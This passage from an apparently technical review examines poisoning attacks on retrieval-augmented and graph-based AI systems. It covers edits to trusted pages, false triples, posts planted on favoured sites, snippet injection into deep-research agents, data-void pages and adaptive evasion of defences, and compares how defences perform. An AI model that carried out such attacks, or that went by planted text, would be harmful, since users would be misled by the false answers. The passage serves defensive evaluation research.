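The attacks described so far all add documents. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, instead assume an attacker who can make small edits to trusted pages, as anyone can on Wikipedia. One of their two attacks breaks extraction. To build a graph, the software has to recognise that "the Arlen Bridge", "the crossing" and "it" refer to the same thing. The attack makes such references vaguer, so that one entity becomes several disconnected ones in the graph.

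The researchers changed 60 words in a 134,072-word document. GraphRAG's accuracy fell from 95% to 50%, and LightRAG's fell from 90% to 45%. Swapping words for synonyms without targeting the references lowered both only to 85%. After the attack, GraphRAG's graph had about as many entities and links as before, but it kept only 56% of the original entities and 28% of the original links. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since a language model seldom extracts exactly the same graph twice and the published comparison has no second graph of the unedited text. The accuracy figures are also rough because each document had only 20 to 30 questions.

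This attack can work without stating anything false, so comparing the edited pages with a curated graph would reveal no contradiction. The damage appears later, when links are missing and the system can no longer assemble some answers.

The second attack in the study corrupts the input to extraction by rewriting a few passages about the best-connected entities. The extracting model then records the altered facts as it would any others. The attack produced the intended wrong answers to 91% of the targeted questions on average over three documents, compared with 70% for *PoisonedRAG*. The average edit was 155 to 334 words long, depending on the document. Filters for unnatural or suspicious text missed nearly all the edits in both attacks.

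An attacker who can edit the graph does not need to change any text. Zhao and colleagues inserted false triples directly into extracts from Freebase, a curated graph that predates Wikidata. They added at most 20 triples per question to extracts that averaged about 4,200, used only entities and relations already in the graph, and deleted nothing. They tested four retrieval systems on a standard set of questions, scoring each system's list of answers by F1:

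| System | F1 before | F1 after | Lists exactly right before | Lists exactly right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 38.1 | 45.8% | 8.9% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 50.2 | 51.3% | 27.5% |
| GCR | 71.1 | 63.9 | 44.3% | 34.5% |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 46.3 | 31.9% | 25.9% |

Twenty random false triples lowered RoG's F1 by only three points, so the placement of the triples caused most of the damage. RoG relies on a model trained on the graph for its final answers. GCR uses such a model only to propose candidates and has a general-purpose model choose among them, which may explain why it lost less.

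In one of their examples, the question asked which languages people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office, which is Chile. Before the attack, RoG answered "Spanish". The attack added links from Chile to Italian, French, German and others, and RoG then answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. A country can have many languages, so the false links don't contradict anything in the graph. A checker that used the poisoned graph would mark Italian as supported.

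### A curated table against planted regulations

Few studies test a curated reference against poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, does so with 150 questions about UK building guidance, such as what the minimum width of an escape stair is. It tests LightRAG, which gives the generator both the original passages and descriptions from an extracted graph.

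With five planted texts per question, an attack in the style of *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 33 questions and one in the style of GRAGPoison on 22. Liang and colleagues had found the opposite order on LightRAG. The results may differ because the thesis removed the claim of recency from the graph attack, and GRAGPoison depended most on that claim. The thesis counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's value appeared in the answer and the true value did not. The true value was missing, whether or not the attacker's value appeared, from about 60% of answers under the text attack and about half under the graph attack.

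The curated reference was a table of 145 approved values, which covered 74 of the 150 questions. Before the generator answered, software removed any link in the retrieved part of the graph that contradicted the table. This had no measurable effect on the graph attack, which succeeded in 15.7% of answers without the table and 16.7% with it. The software did not inspect the original passages, so the planted ones still reached the generator. The planted claims also concerned which buildings a rule applied to, which cannot be checked against a table of numbers. Comparing the final answer with the table might have caught wrong numbers on the covered questions, but the experiments did not test this.

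In the tests, a separate filter removed every passage from documents outside an approved list, yet a few attacks still succeeded. For each of two affected questions, He recorded the generator's full prompt three times and found the false claim in the graph's descriptions every time. LightRAG writes these descriptions when it builds the graph and does not record which documents they came from. A false claim can therefore remain in an extracted graph after a filter has removed its source.

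### Gaps, edits and true news

Even a table made for a known set of questions covered only half of them. A general graph will have more gaps on obscure subjects, which also have few reliable pages. A curated graph could correct the answer in the fourth Arlen case, but it is unlikely to have an entry for a bridge that no genuine page describes. Software therefore has to treat "absent" as no evidence for or against a claim. Rejecting absent claims would exclude many true ones, while accepting them would let an attacker get past the check just by picking questions outside the graph.

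Attackers cannot always exploit the gaps. One attack in the thesis moved the false value to a related quantity that the table did not cover. It found such a quantity for only 32 of 72 questions and succeeded in one of 96 answers, even with no defence running. A false claim about a different quantity often fails to answer the question.

Zhao and colleagues point out that users can edit many widely used graphs, including Wikidata. An attacker who plants a page that dates the bridge to 1947 can enter the same year in the graph, and the check will return "supported". An operator can guard against this by using a copy of the graph from before the suspect pages appeared, but that copy will lack every genuine change since then.

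Those missing changes can make a true answer appear to contradict the graph. Suppose the software flags 50 answers, of which 30 are false and 20 correctly report recent changes that the graph lacks. Then 40% of the flags are on true answers. That share will be higher after a major event, when many facts change before anyone updates the graph.

The building guidance has examples of both kinds of contradiction. In one experiment, He planted three fabricated amendment notices dated 2026, and all 18 answers repeated the new figures as current. A typical answer gave the true stair width, 800 mm, as the 2019 figure and added that an amendment had raised it to 900 mm. The scoring rule marked many of these answers correct because they still included the true value. Another experiment added to the corpus a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance. Of 20 questions that depended on it, the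 system answered three correctly without the amendment and 16 with it. A table frozen before 2026 would contradict any value that either kind of notice had changed, and it would not show which notice was genuine.

A contradiction is stronger evidence if the fact cannot change. The Arlen Bridge opened once, so a page that contradicts the graph by giving 1947 cannot be reporting an update, and an attacker would have to present the year as a correction. The bridge's weight limit can change at any time. For such facts, both the graph and the answers need dates, as in (Arlen Bridge, weight limit, 40 tonnes, from 1998). If a later-dated page gives 20 tonnes, the software can mark the claim as a possible update and look for confirmation from the authority that sets the limit. LightRAG handled dates poorly. On two questions that asked which official document a value came from, it never named the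 right one.

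## The standing of the source

Even when a knowledge graph has no entry for the Arlen Bridge, software can check who published a page about it. A county archive has a long record that other people can examine, while a website registered last month has none. This difference does not depend on what either page claims about the bridge.

### Four measures of standing

An allowlist names the sites or documents a system may retrieve from. The other common measures are a page's search rank, the reputation of its domain (the part of a web address that identifies the site) and the publisher's digital signature.

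| Signal | What it measures | Who controls it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Whether somebody has approved the source | The system's operator | Errors and planted text inside approved sources |
| Search rank | How well the page fits the query and the search engine's standards | The search engine | Whether the page is right |
| Domain reputation | The site's age, the links to it and any past abuse | Search engines and security companies | Who wrote the page, and whether the site has changed hands |
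| Publisher's signature | Who issued the text, and whether anyone has altered it since | The holder of the signing key | Whether the publisher is reliable |

The generator cannot alter any of these, because other people and programs set them and the signing key stays with the publisher. It can still call a travel blog "the official site" in its answer. The software should therefore take the publisher's name from the retrieved address and show it to the reader.

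A high search rank is weak evidence that a page is correct. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten highly ranked Google results for each of 1,000 questions and had a language model compare every page with a reference answer. The model judged only 51.7% of the pages correct. Some of the others may not have addressed the question, and some reference answers may have been out of date. Even so, the result matters for designs such as ReliabilityRAG that break ties by rank.

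A publisher can sign a page with the same public-key method that some systems use for tool receipts. The signature stays with the text when others copy it. If an attacker changes 1931 to 1947 in a copy of the archive's page, the signature no longer matches. Ordinary web encryption protects only the connection to a site and leaves no proof on the stored copy.

An attacker can also sign a page, using a different key. That signature will be valid, so the software needs a list of trusted publishers and their keys to know which key belongs to the archive. An old version of a page keeps its valid signature after the publisher corrects the page, so the signed text also needs a date.

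### A site's authority and its users' posts

Domain reputation describes a site, but on many sites anyone can open an account and post. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity. The answers contained 17,211 citations. Each service's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a service's ten most-cited sites. The researchers then tried to register and post on 22 publishing platforms, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15.

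Frequent citation can also have little to do with quality. Wenxin, the search service of the Chinese company Baidu, gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's own sites, 13.7 times the share those sites received from the other services.

Liu and colleagues next published articles on sites that the services already favoured. Within a week, eight of the ten services cited their articles about an invented concept. Only three cited their articles on a familiar matter of opinion, and three cited those on an invented product. Existing pages on the familiar subject may have crowded out the new articles, but the topics differed in too many ways to be sure. In a repeat with ten more invented topics and three posts on each, posts on nine of the topics reached at least one service, and 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a post.

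The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. For five obscure places, the researchers put one article on a favoured site and a matching one on a site that the services rarely or never cited. The article on the favoured site appeared first every time. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before any service cited one, and none of the 40 posts on a self-hosted website was cited within a week. Checking a source's standing therefore keeps out a stranger with a new website, but it does much less against one with an account on a well-known site, who exploits the assumption that a site's authority extends to everything on it.

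Removing a planted post may not immediately remove its claim from answers. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, and the Chinese service Doubao still cited the invented concept on each of the next four days. They also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm delivered 13 posts within 28 minutes, and Doubao cited one within the hour. The posts came from accounts with a history of activity on unrelated subjects, so a rule against new accounts would have missed them. This was a single purchase, so it gives no success rate.

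### One comment, many reports

A deep-research agent runs many searches for one question and writes a long report from the results. The searches often return the same pages, so a single planted text is diluted less than the number of searches would suggest. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open agents in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. User-generated pages, such as Reddit threads and YouTube videos, made up 17% to 23% of the URLs retrieved. One agent retrieved the same video for 11 differently worded product questions.

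The researchers used software to intercept the search results and insert about 13 words recommending an invented entity into the snippet for one frequently retrieved page per topic. They posted nothing online. The attack's success rate is how often the altered snippet reached the agent multiplied by how often the agent then named the entity.

| Agent | Snippet reached the agent | Report named the entity, if it did | Report named the entity, all runs |
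|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

When the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, the planted text was at most 4% of what they retrieved. They still named the entity in 30% to 53% of the runs that the text reached.

The attack's success depended heavily on the subject. Among exposed runs, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30%. On weight-loss supplements, the attack never reached an agent, because almost no user-generated page recurred in the searches. But when Zhang and colleagues took 460 questions from online supplement communities and kept only compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them, one agent recommended a non-existent compound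 in 10% of its reports. Moderators of such communities had already reported real attempts of this kind.

The researchers could not test commercial agents without planting text on the live web, so they counted citations instead. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 from OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's agent may therefore be less exposed to planted text, although a citation list doesn't include everything an agent has read.

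Filters for strange text would not help here. The planted text was slightly more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter that removes awkward writing would discard honest users' posts first. The best of three detectors scored 0.675, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Pages planted in data voids

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, ran their test on the live web. They drafted 90 short false claims in business, health, law, politics and technology, using five known ways to create or exploit a data void. After discarding those that were unclear, potentially harmful or already covered online, they published one page for each of the remaining 56. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical), which gave 504 answers.

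The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation. The table adds up the published results for each kind of void. All the claims in the last column were on pages that Google had indexed.

| Kind of void | Answers with the planted page | A claim that did well | A claim that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent event | 49% | Green jackets at an AI summit were political branding (9 of 9) | An energy meeting raised legal questions about a fungus-based plastic (1 of 9) |
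| Invented term | 33% | "Mandate Skew Index" (7 of 9) | "Sidewalk Rule Patching" (1 of 9) |
| Obsolete term | 29% | "Smoke-filled rooms" now make policy by emoji (8 of 9) | Infrared transfer between phones is returning (0 of 9) |
| New name for a known idea | 27% | "Procedural Risk Acknowledgment Protocol", for informed consent (6 of 9) | "Freedom of Medical Movement Rules", for health-data rules (1 of 9) |
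| Conspiracy question | 19% | Companies set marketing budgets by team excitement (8 of 9) | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside (0 of 9) |

The mix of websites differed between rows. After the researchers adjusted for this, questions about recent events still did best and conspiracy questions worst, but the researchers could not distinguish the other three kinds from the average. Conspiracy questions may trigger the models' safeguards, though the study did not test that explanation.

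The site hosting a page mattered most. Pages on an established domain appeared in 56% of answers, and pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 29%. The 15 pages on new sites that nobody had submitted never appeared, which may be because the search engines had not found them rather than because the models distrusted them. The effect of the domain also varied by model. Gemini's rate rose from 14% on the new sites to 78% on the established domain, while ChatGPT's was 43% on the new sites and 38% on the established domain.

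Neither the user's choice of model nor a sceptical tone greatly affected whether the page appeared. Only 26.8% of the answers that used its content carried any warning. Sceptical questions raised this share, to as much as 54% with ChatGPT.

### Fake shops and wrong numbers

Criminals already exploit questions of this kind. In a test described in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy 151 brands. Risky shops, including imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) puts the sample at 6,795 answers. Of the answers with a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands fared worst,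 perhaps because they have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

A data void can also open when a business closes. In June 2026, TechSpot's *PSA* reported that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reported that some of them copied Russell & Bromley, a retailer that had stopped trading independently. The name still had a reputation, but no independent shop was left to claim it. Researchers suspected that someone had planted pages for the chatbots to find, a tactic that is hard to distinguish from ordinary search manipulation.

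Contact details are another obvious target. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, by the security company Netcraft, covers 2,905 chatbot responses to questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft found malicious links in 1.7% of them. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports a smaller test, in which the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI search tools 178 questions about company phone numbers. The 36% covers all wrong numbers, which may have been planted, invented or out of date.

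An allowlist of exact addresses is a good remedy for these questions. A bank has the authority to decide its own login page, so software can look up the address in a register the bank has confirmed and ignore every other page. No comparable authority exists for most questions about history, health or products.

### When to decline

In the fourth Arlen case, every page gives 1947, so counting votes, grouping copies and extracting a graph all find no conflicting date. Suppose a second little-known bridge really did open in 1947, and has the same number of pages, worded the same way but all honest. Any check that only compares the pages with one another receives the same input for both bridges, so it must either accept both dates or reject both.

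The standing of the sources can separate the two bridges if the honest pages are on established sites and the planted ones are not. If it cannot, the system has to decide whether an answer is worth the risk. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs *c*. With probability *p* of being right, answering is better than declining only if

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or equivalently p > c / (1 + c)

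If a wrong date does as much harm as a right one does good, *c* is 1 and the system should answer when *p* is above 50%. If a wrong phone number could empty someone's bank account, *c* might be 19 and the threshold rises to 95%, which is more confidence than a few pages of unknown origin can usually justify.

Models can decline to answer in a data void when they find nothing. Before Guerra and colleagues published their pages, they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims, and it denied 17. It related the other six to something real, three times with unsupported additions. Problems begin once a single page appears, because a search that returns one weak source looks like a success. Software could count the pages from established sources that address the question and treat a count of zero as a void, however many other pages there are.

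Such a rule will also reject true claims about small communities, new research and events of the past hour. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that telling planted claims from niche or emerging views may need human judgement. A less drastic option is to report the evidence without endorsing it: "Five recent pages on sites with no record give 1947. No established source gives a date." Even this is too risky for a bank's phone number, because some readers will dial it despite the caveat.

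### Machine-written pages

Language models can cause the opposite of a data void by supplying too many pages. Yu and colleagues simulated this by taking the ten Google results for each question and adding 20 machine-written articles, one at a time. Each article combined several of the original pages and used their distinctive keywords, as a commercial content farm might.

When machine-written articles made up half of the pool, they filled 68% of the top ten results under a keyword ranker and 76% under a language-model ranker. At two thirds of the pool, they filled about 80% under both. An operator who monitored answer accuracy alone would have missed this shift, because accuracy hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with the keyword ranker and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language-model ranker.

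One reason is that the articles were better than the pages they replaced. The judge rated 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. But they were rewrites of the same ten pages, so they added no independent evidence. Yu and colleagues conclude that source variety collapsed, but they measured only the share of machine-written results and did not trace where each claim came from. Even so, if an original page had been wrong, its rewrites could have repeated the error in many different wordings.

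The researchers also ran the simulation with articles that contained deliberate factual errors. Once these made up at least half the pool, they took 19% to 24% of the top ten places under the keyword ranker, but almost none under the language model. The language model may have scored them as less relevant without detecting the errors, because they were written without the original pages, whereas the helpful articles borrowed keywords and content from those pages. The generator cited the misleading articles in at most 0.5% of cases, and accuracy with the keyword ranker fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

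### The price of a strict list

With an allowlist that admits the two archives but not the travel sites, the system would answer 1931 in the second Arlen case. In the data void, it would retrieve nothing and decline to answer. It would also miss any useful sources left off the list.

Zhang and colleagues measured part of that loss by blocking eight user-generated sites in Co-STORM. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the agent did not search for replacements. A language model's rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that such ratings mostly reflect writing quality and do not capture the loss of first-hand experience. Their caution is reasonable, particularly for subjects such as cancelling a broadband contract, where other customers' accounts may be more informative than any official page. But the measured loss is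 small, and it may be worth accepting for medical or financial questions.

Blocking known unreliable sites leaves the unknown ones in place. A list of approved sites excludes those too, provided it matches exact addresses rather than familiar names. A June 2026 article under Techdirt's *hallucinations* tag describes News-USA Today, a site unconnected with the newspaper *USA Today*. Within two months, the site had quoted at least five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

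Approved publishers make mistakes as well. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a publication by the accounting firm KPMG that contained many AI hallucinations. KPMG would be on many allowlists, and its signature on the document would have been genuine. Wikipedia is another likely choice, but Zhang and colleagues recall that one editor added hundreds of fake articles on Russian history to its Chinese edition, and they went undiscovered for over a decade.

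A short list of approved sources also makes such errors harder to find. If the county archive were the only approved source on the bridge and had mistyped the year, every answer would repeat the mistake, and the system would never read the pages that could expose it. An operator can reduce this risk by letting the system check other pages for disagreement, while still requiring that the answer come from an approved source. Planted pages could then cast doubt on a correct date, but the system could not take its answer from them.

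## How the checks compare when attacked

Most defences come with a test by their designers, and a defence that does well in one test can do badly in the next. RobustRAG, which has the generator answer from each passage separately, is a good example because other researchers often use it for comparison. Four studies ran it on Natural Questions against the texts of *PoisonedRAG*. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with six other defences. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) each introduced a new defence and compared it with RobustRAG. Dahal and Xiong adapted RobustRAG's keyword version to run on the same saved passages as two other defences.

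| Test of RobustRAG | Generator | Planted passages | What counts as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Nearly all of the five retrieved | A language model's judgement | 31% |
| Jiao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Five of ten | The target answer appears | 30% |
| Jiao and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | Five of ten | The target answer appears | 76% |
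| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | Four for each honest one | The target answer appears | 84% |
| Dahal and Xiong | Llama-3-8B | Five per question | The target answer appears | 82% |
| Dahal and Xiong | Llama-3-8B | Five per question | A language model's judgement | 47% |

Changing the generator moved the rate from 30% to 76% in one test, and changing the scoring rule moved it from 82% to 47% on the same answers in another. Rates from different tests therefore cannot be used to rank defences. All four tests also violate RobustRAG's assumption that useful honest passages outnumber planted ones.

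### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues avoids some of these problems by running 13 attacks and seven defences in one framework. Seven attacks aim for a particular wrong answer. Three try to make the system refuse a given question, and three try to make it refuse any question with a trigger phrase. For each category, the researchers chose 100 questions for which the system did not already give the attacker's answer. They ran every test five times and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The table gives the ranges on Natural Questions for the first two categories:

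| Defence | What it does | Success of wrong-answer attacks | Accuracy under those attacks | Success of refusal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51–97% | 1–33% | 59–87% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question | 60–96% | 0–27% | 55–97% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that a language model finds improbable | 50–98% | 0–34% | 63–88% |
| Norm filter | Removes passages whose vectors have unusual lengths | 50–97% | 0–34% | 63–87% |
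| InstructRAG | Has the model reason about which passages to trust | 36–62% | 37–57% | 0–7% |
| AstuteRAG | Compares the passages with what the model remembers | 33–69% | 23–48% | 0–8% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately | 23–31% | 39–46% | 11–53% |
| TrustRAG | Filters suspicious passages, then compares the rest with what the model remembers | 3–6% | 68–72% | 0–1% |

TrustRAG did best by a wide margin. It relies partly on the generator's memory, which planted documents cannot alter but which may be wrong. Many Natural Questions items concern well-known facts, but memory should help much less with questions about an obscure bridge or yesterday's news. Even with TrustRAG, about a quarter of the answers were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted, and the researchers call its protection partial.

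The attacks succeeded much less often on test sets to which the researchers had added passages with the right answer. On Natural Questions, the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* fell from 62% to 11% after a medium addition and to 3% after a large one. In the original corpus, the top five passages usually include only one with the right answer, even without an attack. The added passages closely match the question, so they displace planted texts from the top five and give the generator more support for the right answer.

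The success rate of CorruptRAG, which makes its false answer look newer, fell less. Its stronger variant dropped from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. After the medium addition, its texts made up a slightly smaller share of the retrieved set than *PoisonedRAG*'s but succeeded more than four times as often. The difference therefore comes from how persuasive each text is, not from how often the retriever returns it.

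An operator cannot simply copy this remedy. The researchers knew the right answers and added only passages that contained them, whereas a real corpus includes whatever people publish. In the second Arlen case, most of the added passages might repeat 1947. Retrieving more passages from the original corpus helped little because most of the extra passages were irrelevant.

### A technical corpus and a general one

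The subject of the corpus can matter as well as its size. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents in two collections: 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security, and 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The attacks aimed to extract dangerous advice, such as how to get round a login system. An attack counted as a full success only if the retriever returned both documents for the target question and returned them for fewer than 30% of harmless questions, a proxy for going unnoticed.

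On Wikipedia, the retriever returned both planted documents in all nine attacks of a first trial and all 25 of a second, which used a sample of 2,000 articles. None of these attacks was a full success, because the retriever also returned the planted documents for most of the harmless questions. Thornton attributes this to the rarity of security terms on Wikipedia, which makes a document full of them match any question that touches on security. On the security site, the retriever returned both documents in four of nine attacks, and one attack was a full success.

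Wikipedia's zero does not make it a safe corpus, because an attacker who did not mind being noticed would have reached the generator every time. All the attacks concerned computer security, so the result may reflect a mismatch of subject rather than a property of general collections. There is firmer evidence that a detector's performance depends on the corpus. One that looks for unusual words scored an F1 of 0.40 on Wikipedia but 0.01 on the security site, where words such as "bypass" are ordinary. A filter that works on a general test set may therefore be useless on a company's technical manuals.

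Thornton also tested a hybrid retriever, which combines a vector score *v* with a keyword score *b*, each scaled from 0 to 1:

score = αv + (1 − α)b

Texts tuned only for vector similarity tend to lack the question's exact words, so the keyword part pushes them down the ranking. The results on the security site were:

| Attack | Retriever | Both documents returned | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
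| Tuned for vectors | Vectors only | 38% | 6% |
| Tuned for vectors | Hybrid, α from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned for vectors and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.7 | 100% | 20% |
| Tuned for vectors and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.5 | 100% | 36% |
| Tuned for vectors and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.3 | 100% | 44% |

Thornton compares the 38% with the 20% to 44%, but these are different measures. On either measure, the attacker who allowed for keywords did better against the hybrid retriever than the less informed attacker did against the plain one. Sampling may explain part of this, since the informed attacks ran on only 2,000 posts and so competed with fewer honest ones. Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or less, but the figures support 0.7, which blocked the simple attack just as well and held the informed attacker to the lowest rate.

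### Prevented and introduced answers

A defence can block some attacks but also cause the generator to give the attacker's answer when it otherwise would not have. Counting only blocked attacks misses the second effect. To measure both, Dahal and Xiong saved four answers to each question, using clean and poisoned passages, each with and without the defence. They kept the target answer and the generator the same across all four.

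Let *P* be the share of questions on which the defence removes the target answer under attack, and *J* the share on which it introduces it. The net benefit is

N = P − J

The table gives counts for 100 HotpotQA questions, each with one planted text. The first four numeric columns count answers that contain the target answer anywhere. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer endorses the target answer.

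| Defence | Clean passages | Poisoned passages | Prevented | Introduced | Poisoned passages, target endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 60 | | | 35 |
| RobustRAG's keyword version | 7 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 34 |
| A warning in the prompt | 4 | 72 | 7 | 19 | 61 |
| TrustRAG | 29 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

TrustRAG blocked 20 of 60 attacks, but its net count was zero. A third measure is how many target answers the poison adds to those already given on clean passages. This fell from 43 (60 − 17) without the defence to 31 (60 − 29) with it, but only because the target answer appeared more often on clean passages.

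The simple count also understates TrustRAG's benefit, because its long answers sometimes mention the target only to question it. The researchers read all 40 pairs of answers in which TrustRAG had changed the result. They confirmed 16 of the 20 failures it appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 it appeared to cause, since the other 14 answers mentioned the target only to question it. TrustRAG therefore had a net benefit on these questions.

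Scoring by endorsement also reverses a ranking on Natural Questions. With one planted text, the target appeared in 46 answers with TrustRAG and 42 with the keyword version of RobustRAG, but the judge found that 7 TrustRAG answers and 20 RobustRAG answers endorsed it. The warning in the prompt made results worse under either scoring method. GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also switch order depending on the scoring. Thornton ran 15 attack scenarios on five models, and GPT-5.3 repeated the attacker's instructions in seven, the fewest of any model, while Claude repeated them in nine. A judge of safety violations found five for GPT-5.3 and one for Claude.

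Using a language model as the judge adds uncertainty. In a check of 100 answers, GPT-4o-mini gave a definite verdict on endorsement in 69 cases and agreed with people in 64 of them, but it was unsure about another 26. On clean questions it could not decide whether 147 of 200 TrustRAG answers were correct, so Dahal and Xiong leave open how much the defence reduces accuracy. Their endorsement scores and the benchmark both favour TrustRAG, but both relied on GPT-4o-mini, so an error in how it judges long answers could favour TrustRAG in both. Dahal and Xiong also tested adaptations of TrustRAG and RobustRAG rather than exact copies.

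### How much the attacker knows

RAGDefender, the defence that Kim and colleagues built, assumes that planted passages resemble each other more than honest ones do. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works in two stages:

1. Software sorts the passages into two groups by similarity and picks out the five most important words. If more than half the passages contain at least three of those words, it assumes that the larger group is planted. Otherwise it assumes that the smaller one is. The size of that group is its estimate of the number of planted passages.
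2. It finds the most similar pairs of passages and removes the estimated number, starting with the passages that occur most often in those pairs.

GuardRAG, from Jiao and colleagues, also looks for passages that are too alike. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and groups the rest. Each group of three or more gets a score:

suspicion = closeness to the question × log(size + 1) × compactness

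Compactness is roughly one divided by the average distance from the group's centre. The software removes only the highest-scoring group, so the defence assumes that the planted passages form a single group.

Both teams then tested attackers who knew about the defence. The ranges for RAGDefender cover six generators in the first row and five evasion strategies in the second:

| Defence and test set | What the attacker knew | Attack success rate |
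|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender, MS-MARCO | Nothing about the defence | 4–10% |
| RAGDefender, MS-MARCO | The strategy, but no feedback described | 5–15% |
| GuardRAG, HotpotQA | Nothing about the defence | 6% |
| GuardRAG, HotpotQA | That it looks for one tight group | 6% |
| GuardRAG, HotpotQA | How it works, with feedback from it on 15 candidate texts | 23% |

Without GuardRAG, the attacks in the last three rows succeeded on 76% or 77% of questions, so GuardRAG still stopped most of them. Knowing its principle did not help the attacker, but feedback almost quadrupled the success rate and cut accuracy from 88% to 64%. Someone attacking a live service might get similar feedback by asking it questions and reading the answers. RAGDefender's low rates are weak evidence of how it would perform against such an attacker, and Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work. Earlier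 results vary as widely. Knowing the algorithm barely helped against RAGSentinel, while attacks with full access to the model reached a 35% success rate against the attention filter.

The honest passages in the two tests also resembled each other less than those in many real collections do. For Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, Kim and colleagues supplied one honest passage with the answer and filled the rest of the set with irrelevant ones. On MS-MARCO, the average similarity was 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between honest ones, which makes the two kinds easy to tell apart.

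When honest passages resemble each other, RAGDefender runs the same risk as the CoordGuard filter. In the third Arlen case, it could mistake the seven honest passages for the planted group, because most of the ten passages probably share their main words.

Jiao and colleagues measured this kind of error with no attack. GuardRAG's accuracy was 90% on ordinary passages. It stayed at 90% when they added near-copies of the correct passages, because the software removes duplicates first. When they added rewordings instead, GuardRAG removed 36% of the honest passages and accuracy fell to 72%.

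### Falsehoods that nobody planted

An ordinary error has no author trying to win a place in the top five or to persuade the generator. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, imitated such errors by changing one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer of the same type, as if a page gave 1947 for the Arlen Bridge instead of 1931. They tested 15 systems, and counted only questions that the system had answered correctly without documents. If *K* is that set, the misleading rate is

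misleading rate = questions in K answered with the false answer and not the true one ÷ all questions in K

Each system saw the passages with two instructions. One made the documents the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the other let the model overrule them from memory. The table averages the published TriviaQA results over three positions of the altered statement:

| Systems | Documents come first | Memory may overrule |
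|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an API, including GPT-5.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with seven to nine billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Each system has its own set *K*, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Both columns use the same questions, so the effect of the instruction is clearer. Telling the model to put documents first more than doubled the rate for the strongest group. Many RAG systems give such an instruction to prevent invention, and a support check also pushes a system to follow its documents. In a separate comparison on two smaller models, the instruction raised harmful replacements by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points but did not clearly increase corrections of answers that the models had got wrong from memory. On that evidence, the stricter instruction makes answers agree more closely with the documents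 but loses some true answers.

The edits were realistic but not perfect. People checked 1,000 of them, and 88.1% met every criterion. The effect of the instruction was slightly larger when the edits that failed were left out. The pattern was the same for English and Chinese medical questions.

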